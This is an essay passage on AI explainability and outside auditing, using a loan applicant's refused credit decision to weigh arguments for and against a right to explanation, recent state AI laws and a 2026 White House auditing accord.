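The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. If the companies also pay the auditors, the auditors will face the pressures that Brundage and colleagues describe.

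| | Starts | Published safety framework | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Required | Not required, but developers must disclose the part outside evaluators played |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Required | Not the law's main tool, which is publication and incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Required | Required every year from 2028 |
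| White House commitment | By 31 December 2026 | Not the subject of this promise | Promised by six companies |

These measures are for checking safety claims and practices. They don't require that anyone be able to explain how a model works before it is released. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that gives novices significant help with making a biological weapon. An auditor can check whether the developer ran a suitable test, what the result was, and whether the developer kept its promise, without knowing which part of the network makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

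This could change if developers start to rely on interpretability for their safety claims. If a developer wrote that it had inspected a model's internal workings and found no sign of a hidden objective, an auditor would have to evaluate an explanation. To do that properly, she would need access to those workings, which a framework posted on a website doesn't provide.

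## Can a model meet one criterion and fail the other?

A model can meet the builder's criterion and fail the outsider's, or the other way round. The table gives an example of each combination at a lender like Lang's.

| | Outsiders can examine and dispute an explanation | Outsiders can't |
|---|---|---|
| Builders understand the model | A published scorecard with a right of appeal | A secret scorecard |
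| Builders don't understand the model | A neural network that outsiders can test, with a file that applicants can correct | A rented language model and no records |

Suppose a lender uses the scorecard that gives Lang 56 points but keeps it secret and tells applicants only yes or no. American law forbids this for loans, though many employers could do it. The engineer can work out her score in his head and will find nothing wrong with it. But one of her two late payments belongs to somebody else, and he can't see that from the scorecard. Lang could tell him about the mistake, but she doesn't know that late payments count.

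*The network open to outsiders.* Suppose the lender uses a neural network that nobody understands. The lender shows Lang the figures in her file, corrects them when she sends proof, and runs the network again. It also lets an auditor submit test applications. Lang spots a late payment that doesn't belong in her file and gets her loan. The explanation she relied on, that she would have passed with one late payment, describes what the network does, not how it works. The engineer can check that explanation too. But if the auditor finds that the network refuses too many people from one neighbourhood, the engineer can only retrain it and repeat the auditor's tests. Without knowing the cause, he can't rule out the same fault in untested cases.

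With the published scorecard, Lang redoes the sum, sees that she would have 62 points with one late payment, and appeals to someone who can grant the loan. The engineer can also find and fix a badly chosen weight.

Suppose the lender using the language model records only the word "refused", and the AI company later replaces the model. The engineer can't reproduce the decision, the auditor has nothing to test, and Lang can't find out what information the model was given about her. Keeping the input, the output and the model version would solve part of this problem without any progress in interpretability.

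A model that meets both criteria is best, but it may be less accurate, more expensive or harder to keep secret. Philosophers and lawyers therefore disagree about how much suppliers should have to explain, and to whom.

### Why people might be owed an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to stand up for themselves. They have an interest in influencing the rules they live under, planning around those rules, and getting mistakes corrected. This interest matters especially in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where others hold most of the power and information. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations if these protect the interest better than the alternatives do, without too great a burden.

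Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence that something went wrong, and she gives the case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder. After a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants wouldn't have known what to do with the same evidence. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not realise that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is doubtful. So she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it.

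Explanations simple enough for everyone to understand may be too vague to use, while explanations tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring general descriptions of the rules and giving people free access to experts who can help them. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

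A general description of how a system works can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian system looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits. The system would calculate his income as $1,000 in every fortnight and send him a debt notice. If he knows the method, he can show that its result is wrong in his case without seeing any code.

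The argument is weaker for complex models, because Vredenburgh relies on technical methods that approximate them with simpler rules. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call such explanations "fool's gold" and would rather use an interpretable model, even if it may be less accurate. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified rule can mislead people into thinking they understand, but expects free experts to deal with many of these cases. However, experts can't tell whether the lender's simplified rule is accurate unless they also have access to the model.

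Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases people have no such right, because the most popular versions of it are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think these cases are too rare to support a general right. Lang's late payment partly supports their view, since she could find the error by reading her file. But cases that require an explanation are hard to count, because people who never receive one may never discover that they had grounds to complain.

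### Describing a rule and justifying it

If the lender publishes its scorecard, Lang can see that a late payment lowers the score by six points, but not why it's six instead of three. Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too complex to follow, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't understand why they would hold. Most laws and technical methods deal only with inscrutability.

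Selbst and Barocas argue that the main legal question is whether the basis for a decision is justified. A description of the rules doesn't settle that, so people fall back on intuition. Intuition sometimes works well. Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Doctors could see that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. These patients did better because they came to hospital sooner and received more intensive care.

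But if the model had linked skin cancer to pneumonia deaths instead, doctors wouldn't know whether the link was real or an accident of the data. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people don't expect, which are the ones intuition is worst at judging.

Selbst and Barocas want developers to record what they chose to predict, which data and alternatives they considered, and why they made their choices. They imagine a lender that uses social media data and refuses Black applicants disproportionately often. Its engineer can explain the data's relevance only by saying that they predict defaults. The lender's records might show that the team had also tested a model without the data and found a larger racial gap. A court could take that into account, even though nobody can explain why the data predict defaults.

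Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that being able to contest an algorithm's decision depends less on seeing inside the algorithm than on understanding why the decision is correct.

The main difficulty with records is that the supplier writes them and may leave out anything it wouldn't want a court to read. Selbst and Barocas also admit that some models will be hard both to understand intuitively and to document. Freiesleben and colleagues credit them with the most detailed account of how explanations and intuitions together help people contest decisions, but conclude that the resulting grounds for contesting them are generally weak. Still, Selbst and Barocas are right that a rule can be readable but unjustified. For example, a lender could use an accurate, readable model to find people in poor areas who will accept overpriced loans, and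 anyone could object to that practice without looking at the model.

### Is good performance enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't require AI systems to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

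London's argument has two main premises. The first is that medical knowledge of causes is often too incomplete to support good explanations, while careful tests can show that something works. The second is that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to more deaths. Suppose a black box detects 95% of cases of a disease and a readable model detects 90%. Among 1,000 patients who have the disease, the readable model would miss 50 more than the black box.

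London also interprets the pneumonia model differently, noting that patients with asthma really were less likely to die, given the care they normally received. The model would correctly predict deaths under standard care, but it would be dangerously wrong if a hospital used it to decide who needed care. London therefore wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has passed tests for, and warns that a readable model may tempt people to mistake its correlations for causes.

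This is a strong argument against requiring builders to understand a medical model before anyone uses it, but someone independent of the builders should still run the tests. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI and help doctors justify their decisions.

The argument is harder to apply to lending. A hospital can often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a lender that refuses Lang never learns whether she would have repaid. It could find out how often refused applicants repay by lending to a random sample of them. But the American lender makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so loans to people with Lang's 64% chance of repaying would lose an average of $60 each. The average repayment rate also wouldn't reveal that Lang's file contains somebody else's late payment.

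Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects more generally that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. If there are other ways to get those things, treating interpretability as the goal rules out good solutions for no reason. This seems right for discrimination, which an auditor can test for without an explanation. But someone still has to verify that the supplier has achieved the goal. Krishnan's argument therefore undermines the builder's criterion more than the demand for outside checks, though it suggests that outsiders could sometimes check something other than an explanation.

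### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as follows:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
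2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

The first premise is plausible for some kinds of transparency because, as Lipton observed, people can also offer only post-hoc explanations. It would be odd to require a detailed account of a network's connections before Lang could accept its decision.

The second premise is weaker. If people are opaque too, perhaps both they and machines should have to do better. Vredenburgh's argument avoids the double standard because it applies to any powerful institution, including a bureaucracy without computers. There are also reasons to hold machines to a higher standard. A faulty model can affect every loan applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only those at one branch. An auditor can also run a model on 10,000 altered applications, but a loan officer asked to judge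 the same person 10,000 times would remember earlier answers. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

### What outside evaluation costs

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* considers several objections to full transparency: it could expose personal data, help people game the system, and erode companies' competitive edge, and it would bring little benefit if the algorithm were too complex to understand.

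Gaming is a problem only if people can improve their score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. If Lang learns that debts count against her and pays them off, she becomes a safer borrower, which is good for the lender. But if she learns that the model favours people who apply on a Tuesday, she can raise her score by applying then, without becoming any more likely to repay. Selbst and Barocas point out that nobody can say in general whether machine learning makes rules easier or harder to game.

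Privacy and trade secrets are better reasons to limit who sees the material than to forgo outside evaluation, because an auditor or court can examine it in confidence. The records that Selbst and Barocas propose would describe the developers' choices and wouldn't have to reveal the model. Firms might still object to publishing their strategy, so the records could stay private until a regulator or court needed them.

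The burden on individuals is harder to avoid. Selbst and Barocas argue that advice on how to get a better result shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. Suppose a fault in a model causes a lender to wrongly refuse 1,000 loans. If 5% of the applicants challenge the decision and half of them win, only 25 get their loans. An auditor who found the fault could have the lender review all 1,000 refusals.

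The same burden made Edwards and Veale doubtful about a right to an explanation in 2017. Selbst and Barocas report that Edwards and Veale distinguished explanations of a model in general from explanations built around one person's data, and argued that other parts of the GDPR could be more useful than either. One is the duty to assess the impact of high-risk data processing. The company must consult the data protection authority if the assessment shows a high risk to people's rights, so the process doesn't depend on a refused applicant complaining. However, these assessments are normally private and wouldn't reveal a mistyped debt, so audits and individual challenges can't replace each other.

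### Different parts of an explanation for different people

An explanation that Lang can understand may be too simple for an auditor to check. Merry and colleagues proposed separating the claim from the evidence in December 2025 to serve both audiences. They also require an account of how the parts of a model combine. For example, someone can know how age and blood pressure each affect a risk score without knowing whether the model adds the two effects or multiplies them.

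Merry and colleagues tried this on PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke over five years. Its developers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients. Merry and colleagues wrote one explanation for each of its 12 inputs, four for groups of inputs, and one for the whole model. They explain, for example, that each additional year of age raises the risk by 7–8%, so the risk roughly doubles over ten years. A patient can understand that, and a statistician can check it against the published formula.

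The same method works for the formula that Lang's European lender used. The lender could tell her that a late payment counts against her as much as earning €16,000 less would if her debt ratio stayed the same. An auditor can confirm this by dividing the weight on late payments, 0.8, by the weight on each €1,000 of income, 0.05.

PREDICT is an easy test, though, because it is a published statistical model and Merry and colleagues wrote their explanations for academics with computational experience. They didn't test whether patients understood the claims or could use them to question a result. They also acknowledge that producing and verifying explanations takes a lot of time and that their framework doesn't measure whether an explanation is useful. With a large neural network, the evidence would often have to come from experiments, which can miss unusual cases.

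Another problem arises when the supplier and the affected person have opposing interests. Merry and colleagues count evidence as adequate if its intended audience accepts the method behind it. A lender could choose its own engineers as that audience and select which true claims to send to Lang. The proposal would meet the outsider's criterion only if someone independent judged the evidence and Lang had a say in which claims the lender had to support.

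Even then, the evidence would show only that the claims are true of the model. Merry and colleagues note that a model can be explainable and still be wrong about the world.
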